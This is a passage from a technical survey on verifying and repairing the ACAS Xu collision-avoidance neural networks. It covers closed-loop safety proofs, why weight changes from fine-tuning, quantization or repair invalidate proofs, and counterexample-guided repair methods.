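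The result depends heavily on the flight model. Julian and Kochenderfer computed their table for intruders that turn at up to 1 degree per second, but the proof assumes that the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exact rates. With even a slight tolerance in the turn rates, the search reached a collision. When the table had a lower penalty for alerts, the networks trained on it passed with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often.

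The proof failed under two other changes. When the two aircraft had equal speeds, the overestimates allowed the intruder to chase the ownship into a collision. With position errors of up to 5%, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right turns, so the search could not rule out endless reversals.

Bak and Tran repeated the test at the same two speeds on the larger ACAS Xu networks and used their backward search to prove the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. So the ACAS Xu prototypes look as safe as HorizontalCAS at these speeds, and the collisions appeared when the speeds could vary.

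Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also searched forwards, using star sets. A star set contains every point of the form c + Vα, where c is a centre, V holds a few directions, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A turn of the aircraft or a weighted sum in a network changes only c and V, so the set stays exact, whereas a box would grow to include extra points. If a ReLU unit switches within the set, the set splits in two, so large starting sets require a lot of computation. According to Bak and Tran, this work on ACAS Xu verified only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

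### Whether the original table would pass

Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, ran the same test on a table and on the networks trained from it. They used an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal table has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB. The 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 units, together take up 792 KB and give the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states.

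The forward search assumed speeds of 186 feet per second for the ownship and 142 for the intruder. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to determine whether the networks prevent collisions. With 34.6 million cells, the search proved that the networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, but it could prove only 781 feet for the table.

Irfan and colleagues then allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary within a tolerance. They also tested encounters in which the aircraft are at the same altitude from the start. The distances below are the minimum separations they could prove, rounded to the nearest foot. A proof of safety requires at least 500 feet.

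| Tolerance (degrees per second) | Table, any approach | Networks, any approach | Table, same altitude | Networks, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 460 | 820 |

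The search proved the networks safe in every case where it proved the table safe, and in three more where it did not. This is good evidence that compression did not make this prototype less safe at these two speeds. It is weaker evidence that the networks are safer than the table, because the search's overestimates may produce a separation below 500 feet that would not actually occur.

The study also shows that a network can fail an open-loop check without causing a collision. Irfan and colleagues sampled about 1% of the regions where the table gives a single advisory and measured the share of each region's volume where the networks were correct. The median network was correct in 99.66% of the volume and the worst in 67.03%, yet the closed-loop proof succeeded.

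No comparable test exists for the table that the networks in Bak and Tran's four collisions were trained to imitate. Their backward search should work directly on the table, because a system that reads its table at the nearest grid point already rounds its inputs. The result would show which of the networks' faults came from the table.

### Deriving a property from the physics

An open-loop property can guarantee safe encounters if it is derived from a model of how the aircraft move. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive such properties using a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous movement.

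Their method starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. A proof in the logic shows that a system which takes only permitted actions never leaves a set of collision-free states, called an invariant. For example, a car that closes on another at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to avoid a crash. The invariant contains the states with at least the required braking distance, and the envelope permits any action that keeps the car in those states.

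The property to prove is then that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. Like the ten ACAS Xu properties, it concerns single outputs, but the permitted actions vary with the state. If this property holds, the system stays safe indefinitely, because each safe step leads to a state where the next step is also safe.

Such properties contain squares and products of variables, which standard network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues replace the curved borders with straight-line bounds, run a standard verifier, and recheck each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. Rechecking is manageable because it deals with one linear region at a time.

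They applied the method to networks for vertical advisories, with six hidden layers of 45 units each. They took the envelope from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, assumed an intruder in level flight, and left out COC advisories. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than COC, and proved that the two for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. They found counterexamples for the other six, in between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one counterexample, the network reverses a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute into a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the two networks they had proved safe failed as well.

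Julian and Kochenderfer proved a similar vertical system safe against level intruders, which seems to contradict these results, but their networks and starting states were different. They begin each encounter at the edge of the system's range, whereas the invariant includes every state from which the ownship can still escape. Some of the counterexamples may therefore start in states that an aircraft following the networks' advice would never have reached.

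The vertical tables may also fail this test. According to Teuber and colleagues, Jeannin and colleagues had already shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

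## Why a change to the network can break what was proved

Open-loop and closed-loop proofs about the ACAS Xu networks are calculations that use the exact values of each network's 13,305 weights and biases. If an engineer changes any of these values, the existing proof covers only the old network. The property may well still hold, but nobody has proved it for the new network.

### How a verified network comes to change

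Developers may retrain a network, usually with extra examples of the inputs it got wrong. The prototypes' developers planned to retrain N(2,9) to correct its failure on property 8. A new version of the lookup table would be a reason to retrain all 45 networks. Retraining can change every weight, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that it often introduces new errors.

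Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining from scratch because it starts from the trained weights and continues training on a small set of examples, typically ones the network got wrong. It does not need the original training data, but without that data, nothing in the process preserves what the network learned from it. The resulting loss of correct behaviour is called drawdown.

Other changes make the network smaller. Pruning removes connections or whole units, and removing a connection has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. In a common scheme with Q bits, the weights of a layer become whole multiples of a step:

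*step = (largest absolute weight or bias in the layer) / (2^(Q−1) − 1)*

With eight bits and a largest weight of 1.27, the step is 0.01, so a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12 and a weight of 0.004 becomes 0. Eight-bit storage would cut the 45 ACAS Xu networks from about 2.4 MB to 0.6 MB.

Repair, which changes a network to make it satisfy a property it violates, also changes the weights. Earlier proofs about the rest of the network's behaviour therefore no longer apply to the repaired network.

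Weights can also change without the developers' knowledge. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study attackers who flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of the memory chip. Flipping the sign bit of an eight-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. An ACAS Xu network with 13,305 eight-bit parameters has 106,440 bits, so a single flip could produce 106,440 different networks. To avoid verifying each one, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacked weight as an unknown within a range and try to prove the property for the whole range. On their ACAS Xu and digit-recognition networks, this was up to 30 times faster than checking the altered networks one at a time.

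### Two effects of one weight

A weight in a ReLU network helps set the linear function inside a region, and it also helps set where the region ends. Sotoudeh and Thakur show both effects in a network with one input, x. For inputs from 0 to 2, only two of its hidden units matter:

- A = max(0, x)
- B = max(0, x − 1)

The output is B − A. Between 0 and 1, unit B is inactive and the output is −x. Between 1 and 2, both units are active and the output is (x − 1) − x = −1. The two linear regions meet at x = 1.

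We can prove the property that the output is at most −0.7 for every x from 0.75 to 0.9. In this range, x − 1 is at most −0.1, so B is inactive and the output is −x, which is at most −0.75.

Suppose someone changes the weight on x in unit B from 1 to 2. The unit becomes max(0, 2x − 1), which is active when x is above 0.5, so the border moves from 1 to 0.5. To the right of the new border, the output is (2x − 1) − x = x − 1. Over the range in the property, the output now runs from −0.25 to −0.1, and every input in that range is a counterexample.

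The edited unit was inactive throughout that range before the change. An engineer who looked only at the old activity pattern would have concluded that its weight had no influence there. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight, which is the usual measure of sensitivity, was also exactly zero there. The property failed because the border moved past those inputs.

Smaller changes to the same weight show the difference between losing a proof and losing the property. If the weight is w, the border lies at 1/w:

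| Weight w | Border | Highest output for x from 0.75 to 0.9 | Property | Old proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.75 | holds | valid |
| 1.1 | 0.909 | −0.75 | holds | same steps still work |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | −0.75 | holds | fails |
| 1.3 | 0.769 | −0.73 | holds | fails |
| 1.4 | 0.714 | −0.64 | fails | fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.10 | fails | fails |

With the weight at 1.2, the property is still true, but the proof's first step is false because B is now active on part of the range. A verifier has to find a new argument for that part. The property itself fails once the weight exceeds 4/3.

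In an ACAS Xu network, a weight in the first hidden layer sets the border of its own unit and also changes the sums that reach the other five hidden layers, so it can move the borders of up to 250 more units. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role "coupling". It makes the effect of an edit hard to calculate because, as the weight changes, a fixed input can fall into different linear regions, and the output changes by a different rule in each.

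The 255 weights and biases in the output layer are an exception. No ReLU follows them, so changing them doesn't move any of the regions. But it does change the scores inside the regions, which can make a different advisory the best one, so the old proofs no longer apply.

### Which proofs lapse when only N(2,9) changes

Property 8 applies only to N(2,9), so a developer who wants to fix that failure can edit this network and leave the other 44 unchanged. All the open-loop proofs about those 44 networks still hold. The edit may change which encounter states the aircraft reaches, and so which inputs the other networks receive, but each proof covers every input in its region.

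When N(2,9) is changed, any proofs of its properties 1, 3 and 4 no longer apply, nor do any local robustness results or checks of its agreement with the table. Five of the 186 problems in the verification competition concern this network, one each for properties 1 to 4 and property 8.

The results for properties 2 and 8 are different because N(2,9) fails property 8 and almost certainly property 2. To recheck a failure, the developer can first run the old counterexample through the edited network. If the output is still forbidden, the property still fails. An allowed output only shows that this one input is no longer a counterexample. Others may remain, and the edit may have created new ones, so a verifier has to search the whole region again.

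A closed-loop result still holds if its analysis never used N(2,9). The system selects this network only after a weak left advisory, when τ is about 100 seconds. Bak and Tran's results for aircraft that stay at the same altitude therefore still hold, because τ is always zero in those encounters.

When τ counts down, whether the safety proof still holds after the edit depends on how far back from the collision the search went. If the system picks the network with the nearest value of τ, it uses the 100-second networks, including N(2,9), only in states at least 90 seconds before the collision. If the search eliminated every path before reaching those states, it never ran N(2,9), and the proof still holds. If the search went back further, the proof relied on N(2,9) not giving certain advisories in certain states. The edited network might give them, so the proof no longer holds.

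An engineer may be able to recover such a proof without a new search. The search rounds its inputs to a grid, so the engineer could run the old and new versions of N(2,9) on every grid state the search used. If both versions give the same advisory at each of these states, the closed-loop proof for the rounded system still holds, even if every weight has changed.

A change that alters some advisories can help in one encounter and do harm in another. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) observe that repairing a controller for some starting states can break it for others. They define the Repair with Preservation problem, in which a repair must not break the controller for starting states where it already worked.

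### What fine-tuning did to N(2,9)

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested fine-tuning as a way to fix violations of property 8. Their repair set was ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the input space that contained violations. Fine-tuning cannot work with an infinite set of inputs, so they used a random sample of points from the slices, including many that the network already handled correctly. They measured drawdown on 5,466 other points on which the original network was correct.

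They first fine-tuned all the weights at once. The procedure was supposed to stop when the network was correct on every point in the repair sample, but that never happened, and they ended it after 1,000 passes through the data, which took 78 minutes. The network was now wrong on 650 (11.9%) of the 5,466 previously correct points, and errors in the repair sample itself had risen from 3 to 181.

The fine-tuned network corrected most of the known violations. On a separate set of 5,466 counterexamples to property 8, it was wrong on only 216, so testing it only on old failures would have shown a 96% success rate.

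A more cautious version changed one layer at a time, penalised large changes to the weights, and stopped when accuracy began to drop on a quarter of the repair sample that it had held back. Drawdown was below 1% whichever layer it changed, but this version did not repair the network either. Errors in the repair sample rose from 3 to between 10 and 50, depending on the layer. Changing either of the last two layers made the network correct on all 5,466 separate counterexamples. The network then did very well on both separate test sets but still gave wrong answers in the slices the repair was meant to fix.

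The error counts use a somewhat stricter standard than Property 8, which allows either clear of conflict or weak left. Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network had ranked higher at each point, so some of the 181 errors, and some of the 650, may be advisories that the property allows.

It is also only one network, trained with one combination of settings picked after a small manual search. Other settings might have worked better, but fine-tuning gives no way to tell whether better ones exist, so a developer can only keep trying.

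### Why low drawdown does not preserve a proof

In the same test, the repair method that Sotoudeh and Thakur propose lost none of the 5,466 points. Even a perfect score like this is a statement about a sample. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random samples all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% with n = 5,466 gives:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5,466) ≈ 0.055%*

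A perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on at most about one input in 1,800. ACAS Xu makes a decision every second, or 1,800 in half an hour.

The real bound is probably weaker because the points may not be independent. The 5,466 counterexamples came from 12 random slices, and Sotoudeh and Thakur say they sampled the correct points in a similar way. Neighbouring points on a slice often share a linear region, so they tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case where each slice passes or fails as a whole, there are only 12 independent samples, and passing all 12 would bound the failure rate at about 22%.

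A bound on the failure rate also doesn't show where the failures are. The region of property 3 makes up about one part in 40 million of the input space. With 5,466 points drawn uniformly at random from the whole space, the chance of at least one landing in that region would be about 1 in 7,000. So the network could violate property 3 on every input the property covers, and the drawdown test would almost certainly miss it.

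The counterexamples in this test must lie in the region of property 8, which does not overlap the regions of properties 1 to 4. If the correct points came from the same region, the test did not check any of those four properties.

High drawdown doesn't prove that a property has been broken, either. The fully fine-tuned network gave 650 new wrong answers, but if they were all in the region of property 8, it may still satisfy properties 1, 3 and 4. Only a new proof or a counterexample would show whether it does.

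### How often a change breaks a proved property

Several studies come close to measuring how often pruning or rounding makes an ACAS Xu network violate a property that was proved for the original network, but none of them measures this directly.

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, randomly changed the weights of five randomly chosen ACAS Xu networks. In some tests they changed every weight by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5% of its value, and in others only 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights. They checked properties 1 to 4 in all the tests, and also checked three local robustness properties in the tests that changed every weight. No verdict changed in any test.

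This is encouraging for eight-bit rounding, whose errors are also roughly random, but the comparison is imperfect for small weights. Eight-bit rounding can move a weight by up to 0.4% of the largest weight in its layer. For a weight smaller than about 8% of the largest, that maximum error is more than 5% of the weight's own value. Four-bit rounding can move a weight by up to 7% of the largest, which is well outside what Yang and colleagues tested.

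We can learn much less about training from random changes, because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose a unit adds up 50 terms of equal size, and each is off by a random amount of up to 5%. The typical error in the total is only about 0.4% of the terms' combined size. If all 50 errors pushed in the same direction, it could reach 5%, about 12 times as much. The changes made in training and repair are selected to push the output in a particular direction, so their effects can add up in this way.

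*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) provides the closest evidence on rounding itself. Li and Li verified quantized versions of all 45 networks against properties 1 and 2. Their type of verifier splits the problem into branches by assuming that certain units are active or inactive, until the assumptions in each branch rule out a counterexample. For each branch, Li and Li found the smallest set of assumptions that rules one out, then checked how many of these sets still did so in the quantized network.

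Rounding left 17.4% of the old proofs whole. Another 76.8% kept at least 95% of their pieces, and the remaining 5.8% kept at least 90%. When a piece no longer works, the verifier has to search that branch again, as with the weight of 1.2 in the small example, but the property may still hold. Since most of the networks violate property 2, many of these pieces probably come from searches that ended in a counterexample, not from complete proofs.

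Pruning damaged the proofs more, although Li and Li tested it only on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. After they removed 20% of the connections, 47.2% of the proofs kept at least four-fifths of their pieces and 16.7% kept a fifth or less. This fits the mechanism, since removing a connection changes its weight by 100%.

One small experiment reported different verdicts for networks of different precision. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) compares an ordinary network with binarized ones, whose weights take only two values, on a simplified part of property 10. In its results table, the ordinary network and a binarized network with eight-bit inputs satisfied the property, while a binarized network with full-precision inputs violated it. However, the text says that neither the ordinary network nor the binarized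 one with full-precision inputs satisfied it. The binarized networks were also trained separately, not rounded from the ordinary one, so the result cannot isolate the effect of lower precision.

The clearest evidence that a change can break proved properties comes from repairing networks. Yang and colleagues took five networks that violate property 2 and applied three existing repair methods to each. CARE finds the weights responsible for a fault and changes them. PRDNN, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, finds the smallest change to one layer that is sufficient for the repair. ART trains the network until a bound on its worst violation reaches zero. Yang and colleagues then checked properties 1, 3 and 4 on the repaired networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues had proved properties 3 and 4 for all five original networks and found no violation of property 1.

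| Method | Property 2 after repair | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 1 holds, 4 fail | 3 hold, 2 fail | 2 hold, 2 fail, 1 timeout | 1 holds, 2 fail, 2 timeouts |
| PRDNN | 2 hold, 2 fail, 1 timeout | 3 hold, 2 timeouts | 1 holds, 4 fail | 1 holds, 4 fail |
| ART | 5 hold | 5 hold | 5 hold | 5 hold |

After repair with PRDNN, 8 of the 15 checks on properties 1, 3 and 4 found a violation. PRDNN had shown no drawdown in the test on N(2,9). The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different networks and repaired different properties, but together they show that a result of no drawdown can be weak evidence about other properties.

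The comparison needs some caution because Yang and colleagues proposed one of the methods and ran the rival ones themselves. They also checked ten local robustness properties on each network. None held after repair with PRDNN, while 60% to 90% held after repair with the other two methods. Those two methods may not have broken the remaining properties, however. When Yang and colleagues limited their own repairs to changes of at most 1% per weight, exactly 70% held on all five networks, which suggests that some of the ten may have failed before repair.

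Even with that 1% limit, the repaired version of N(2,8) violated property 1, although random changes five times as large had altered no verdict in the earlier test. The two tests may not have used the same five networks, so this is not a controlled comparison. It still suggests that keeping weight changes small does not remove the need to verify the network again.

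## Repair by retraining on counterexamples

The fine-tuning of N(2,9) used a list of errors fixed at the start, and nothing checked the inputs between the sampled points. Counterexample-guided repair closes this gap with a verifier. The method is a loop:

1. Run the verifier on the network. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample it returns to a list.
3. Retrain the network with a loss that penalises violations on the listed inputs and departures from the old network's behaviour.
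4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

The verifier searches the whole region in every round, so the loop cannot end in a proof while the region still contains a counterexample. The list keeps old counterexamples because a change that fixes the newest one can bring back an earlier one.

### The two terms of the loss

The loss needs a number for how badly an output breaks the property. Under property 2, the score for clear of conflict (COC), y₁, must not be the highest, so a suitable number is:

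*s = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁*

The output is acceptable if s is zero or more. For new weights θ, the loss is then:

*L(θ) = D(θ) + μ × (sum of max(0, −s) over the listed counterexamples)*

D measures the departure from the old network, and μ sets the price of a violation.

As an invented example, suppose that the scores on one counterexample are 15.2 for COC and 15.0, 14.9, 14.6 and 14.1 for the four turns. Then s is −0.2, and this input adds 0.2μ to the loss. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the COC score, raising the 15.0 score, or both. The D term steers training towards whichever change disturbs the network least elsewhere. Once s reaches zero, the penalty disappears and nothing pushes the scores further apart.

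If μ is too small, training leaves part of the violation in place because removing it would raise D by more than it would lower the weighted penalty. SpecRepair therefore starts with a small μ and raises it until every listed counterexample satisfies the property. Its penalty is proportional to the violation, so a large enough μ can remove the violation completely. A squared penalty tends to leave a small violation however large μ becomes, because it is almost flat near zero.

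### Replacing the missing training data

To compute D, developers need examples of the behaviour they want to keep. The data that trained the ACAS Xu prototypes are not public, but the networks are. Researchers therefore draw inputs at random and label them with the old network's own scores. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, drew 10,000 inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, spread uniformly over the input space. (This is a different group from Yang, Chi and colleagues, who compared CARE, PRDNN and ART.)

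Labels from the old network include its mistakes as well as its correct advisories, so a repaired network that matches the old one perfectly will disagree with the lookup table wherever the old one did.

Uniform samples also rarely fall in the regions that the safety properties cover. Of 10,000 samples, only about two fall in the region of property 2, and the chance that even one falls in the region of property 3 is about 1 in 4,000. D therefore preserves the network's overall behaviour but does almost nothing to keep property 3 true.

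### Property 2 in 34 networks

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, applies the loop with SpecRepair's penalty to 34 networks that violate property 2. Katz and colleagues had counted 35 such networks, and 33 remained after the ReluVal paper rejected the counterexamples for N(4,2) and N(5,3).

The 34 repair cases are all among the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, and they include N(5,3) but not N(4,2). *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists the same 34, so N(5,3) probably does violate the property, although both studies relied on the same verification software, ERAN.

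The number 35 also appears in this literature as the count of networks that violate at least one of the ten properties. This count includes N(1,9), which satisfies property 2 but violates property 7. Some papers give 36, which Yang and colleagues attribute to numerical rounding.

Boetius and colleagues compared two ways of choosing counterexamples. An early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds, while an optimal verifier keeps searching for the worst violation. They gave each repair three hours and measured the repaired network's agreement with the old one on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, excluding counterexamples. The speed comparisons below come from the percentages in their conference slides.

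| | Early-exit verifier | Optimal verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 34 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Median agreement with the old network | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Networks where this verifier gave the faster repair | 33 | 0 |
| Networks where this verifier needed fewer rounds | 6 | 27 |

Retraining on the worst counterexample improves the network more per round, but finding that counterexample takes too long to be worthwhile. The optimal verifier, which searches for it, ran out of time on six networks. These are probably the six on which the early-exit verifier "needed fewer rounds". If so, whenever the optimal verifier finished, it needed no more rounds than the early-exit verifier.

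With the early-exit verifier, agreement ranged from 96.4% on N(4,9) to 99.9% on N(5,3). Even at the median of 99.5%, the advisory changed at about 120,000 grid points. Some of these changes may be improvements, since the old network is not always right, but an improvement lowers agreement as much as a new error does.

Boetius and colleagues also tried to save time with falsifiers, programs that look for counterexamples quickly but cannot prove that none exist. One of them follows the network's gradient from ten random starting points. It works well on image classifiers but generally found no counterexamples in the ACAS Xu networks, even though all 34 had some. A developer who tested only with this kind of search could easily have judged them all safe.

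Another falsifier, SpecAttack, found counterexamples in about a tenth of the time the verifier took. The repair as a whole sped up less, because using SpecAttack sometimes led to extra rounds or a slower final proof.

### Whether the loop always ends

The loop could in principle continue forever, with new counterexamples each time. Boetius and colleagues proved that it must end for some simple models if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample and each retraining succeeds.

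If a model is linear in its inputs, its worst violation over a box lies at a corner. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, so the list of counterexamples can't exceed 32 entries. When the verifier returns a corner already on the list, the retrained model satisfies the property there and, since no other point is worse, everywhere else in the box. The proof also works for a single ReLU unit. As any one input increases, the unit's output either never falls or never rises, so some corner is always among the worst points.

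For linear models, developers can skip the loop and impose the requirement at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 small regression models used in database lookup. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after direct repair, compared with 58% after SpecRepair. The direct method fails only when no repair exists, so SpecRepair missed some possible repairs, though it was limited to two rounds in this test.

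In a full network, the worst point can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so the argument from corners fails. If the region has no limits, the loop may never end. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small ReLU network that has one adjustable number, θ, and must satisfy the following for every real x:

*max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1*

Setting θ to −1 solves the problem, because the second term is then always 1. But the performance measure in this example favours values of θ of zero or higher. Suppose θ is 5. The verifier can return x = 5, where the left side is 0. Retraining raises θ to 6, which fixes x = 5, and the verifier then returns x = 6. Each round raises θ again and moves it further from the solution.

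The ACAS Xu properties have bounded regions, and for neural networks with bounded regions Boetius and colleagues left the question open in 2023.

With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even for a linear model. Suppose a single number θ must be at least as large as every x from 0 to 1, and retraining picks the smallest θ that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. The verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2. Each time, retraining raises θ only to the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, which would complete the repair.

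A small safety margin rules out this kind of failure. Boetius and colleagues required s to be at least 0.0001, rather than at least zero, on the listed counterexamples in their experiments. In the example with θ, the same margin would raise θ by at least 0.0001 per round, so the loop would end within about 10,000 rounds.

A similar argument applies to full networks if the weights stay within fixed limits and every retraining achieves the margin on the whole list. For any earlier network in the loop, the list contains an input on which that network failed and the newest one succeeds by at least the margin. Because scores change only gradually with the weights, the two sets of weights must be at least a fixed distance apart. Only finitely many sets that far apart fit within the limits, but the number could be astronomically large for 13,305 weights and biases, so the argument gives no useful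 bound on running time.

In practice, Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of an endless loop with either verifier. When repairs failed, either time ran out or retraining could not remove the counterexamples already found.

### Training on the whole unsafe set

A single counterexample shows where the network fails but not how far the failure extends. Yang and colleagues replace it with the network's exact unsafe set, which contains every input in the region for which the network produces a forbidden output.

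The method computes the set of unsafe inputs, those with forbidden outputs, one linear region at a time. Within each region, these inputs form a shape with flat sides. Because the network is linear there, the shape's corners correspond directly to corners of the set of forbidden outputs. Training uses all of these corners, which are spread across the whole unsafe set.

For each corner, the method finds the nearest allowed output and adds the distance to the loss. When COC scores 15.2 and the next-highest score is 15.0, the nearest output that satisfies property 2 has both scores at 15.1, about 0.14 away. The method aims slightly beyond that point so that the new output falls just inside the allowed set. After 200 passes of training, it recomputes the unsafe set and repeats the process, for up to 100 rounds.

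One version of the method includes the second loss term, calculated from the 10,000 sampled inputs. The other omits it and relies on a low learning rate and nearby targets to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour.

Their tests compared the method with ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), which trains on an outer bound on the network's outputs. A bound is faster to compute than an exact set but can include outputs that never occur. For example, if a network computes a − b, where a and b both equal an input x between 0 and 1, the true output is always 0. A bound that treats a and b separately allows anything from −1 to 1, so the network appears to violate a requirement that the output stay below 0.5. Training would then change the network even though it already meets the requirement. ART's refinement step reduces such errors by computing tighter bounds.

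Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the 35 networks that violate at least one property and measured agreement with the old networks on the 5,000 test inputs.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact sets, without sampled inputs | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
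| Exact sets, with sampled inputs | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

A repair with exact sets and no sampled inputs changed about 13 of the 5,000 test advisories on average, while basic ART changed more than 250. Both methods removed N(2,1)'s violation of property 2. The network had already satisfied properties 3 and 4, but ART also shifted its outputs throughout the regions of those properties, while the exact method hardly changed the outputs there.

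The comparison somewhat favours the exact method, because Yang and colleagues ran ART with its default settings but tried six settings for their own version with sampled inputs and kept the best result for each network. This extra tuning cannot explain the whole gap, since their version without sampled inputs used one setting for every network and did almost as well.

Computing exact sets takes much longer when a property covers a large region. On 33 of the networks, the exact method took 66 seconds on average, about the same as ART's 71. It took two hours on N(1,9) and one hour on N(2,9), where properties 7 and 8 cover much more of the input space. ART took little more than a minute on each.

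Yang and colleagues also adapted the loop to controllers that learn by trial and error. The loop starts new practice runs from unsafe states and penalizes each forbidden action. They repaired three rocket-landing controllers five times each, and all 15 repairs succeeded. Most of the repaired controllers earned slightly higher rewards than before, but in the worst case the reward fell by 16.5%.

### Smaller regions and borrowed answers

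Dong and colleagues change the loop by first dividing the property's region into smaller pieces. If the verifier cannot prove the property on a piece, they make a separate copy of the network for it and adjust the outputs of a few hidden units, on average three of the 300, until the proof succeeds. The result is a set of networks with a switch that sends each input to the one for its piece, so a repair in one piece cannot affect another.

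Dong and colleagues report that they repaired 98.46% of the pieces on average, but 4 of their 36 repair tasks ended with at least one faulty piece. They suggest that the system should raise an alarm in those pieces. The repaired networks gave the same output as the originals on 97.51% of test inputs. This figure is not comparable with the 99.5% for Boetius and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues took their test inputs from the property's own region, where the changes are concentrated. Boetius and colleagues used a grid covering the whole input space. Verification took 99.98% of the repair time on the ACAS Xu networks, so a faster way of adjusting the units would have saved almost no time.

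Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, change how the loop corrects a counterexample. From the area where the network fails, they sample both inputs it handles correctly and inputs it gets wrong. They relabel each input it gets wrong with the average of the most similar correct outputs, or with the single closest correct output if that average would break the property. They then train the network on these labels in the ordinary way, without the violation penalty.

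This is much faster than computing exact sets. Repairing N(2,9) took 87 seconds, compared with 2,167 for Veritex, which implements Yang and colleagues' method. But Liang and colleagues judge success on 5,000 test samples and do not prove that the repaired networks are safe. Their perfect score on all three test networks is therefore evidence from samples, as zero drawdown is. One of the three, N(3,3), is not among the 35 networks with known violations, so it may have had nothing to repair.

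### What the final proof covers

When the loop ends in a proof, the proof covers only the properties checked in the verifier's last run. Boetius and colleagues repaired and verified only property 2. Properties 1, 3 and 4 also apply to all 34 networks, but any earlier proofs of them no longer held after the first retraining.

Neither high agreement on the grid nor low drawdown can replace those proofs. A grid with 30 values for each of the five inputs has 24.3 million points, which matches the reported size. If the values were evenly spaced over the full range, neighbouring distance values would be about 2,100 feet apart, and none would fall within the 300-foot band that property 3 covers.

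Developers can close this gap by giving each property its own violation term and its own verifier run. Yang and colleagues define a repair as successful only if all the network's properties hold, including those it satisfied before. ART evidently also trained on properties that already held, since it changed N(2,1) in the regions of properties 3 and 4. This may explain why, of the three methods Yang, Chi and colleagues compared, only ART kept properties 1, 3 and 4 on all five networks.

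A network that passes all these checks may still satisfy its properties only narrowly, because the penalty has no effect once an output is just inside the allowed set. Rounding the weights afterwards could move some outputs back outside it, so a developer who plans to store the weights in eight bits has to run the verifier on the rounded network.

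## Repair by solving for the weight change

Retraining adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. If it fails, the developer cannot tell whether no repair exists or the steps missed one. Other methods treat the weight change as an unknown, write the requirement as conditions on it, and compute the smallest change that meets them. If no change of the permitted kind works, the solver can prove it.

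### Why the exact search is slow

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Katz and colleagues take a few inputs with known correct outputs and look for the smallest change to one layer that makes the network right on all of them. They search with a verifier, fixing the inputs and solving for the weight changes, which is the reverse of how a verifier is normally used.

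The search is slow because changing a weight can switch units on or off, even when the input stays fixed. In an ACAS Xu network, a change to the first hidden layer can switch any of the 300 units, and the units that switch can differ between inputs. Three inputs therefore give 900 on-or-off choices, or up to 2⁹⁰⁰ combinations.

According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the problem is NP-hard even for a single layer, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. They report that Goldberger and colleagues' method had repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network after a few days.

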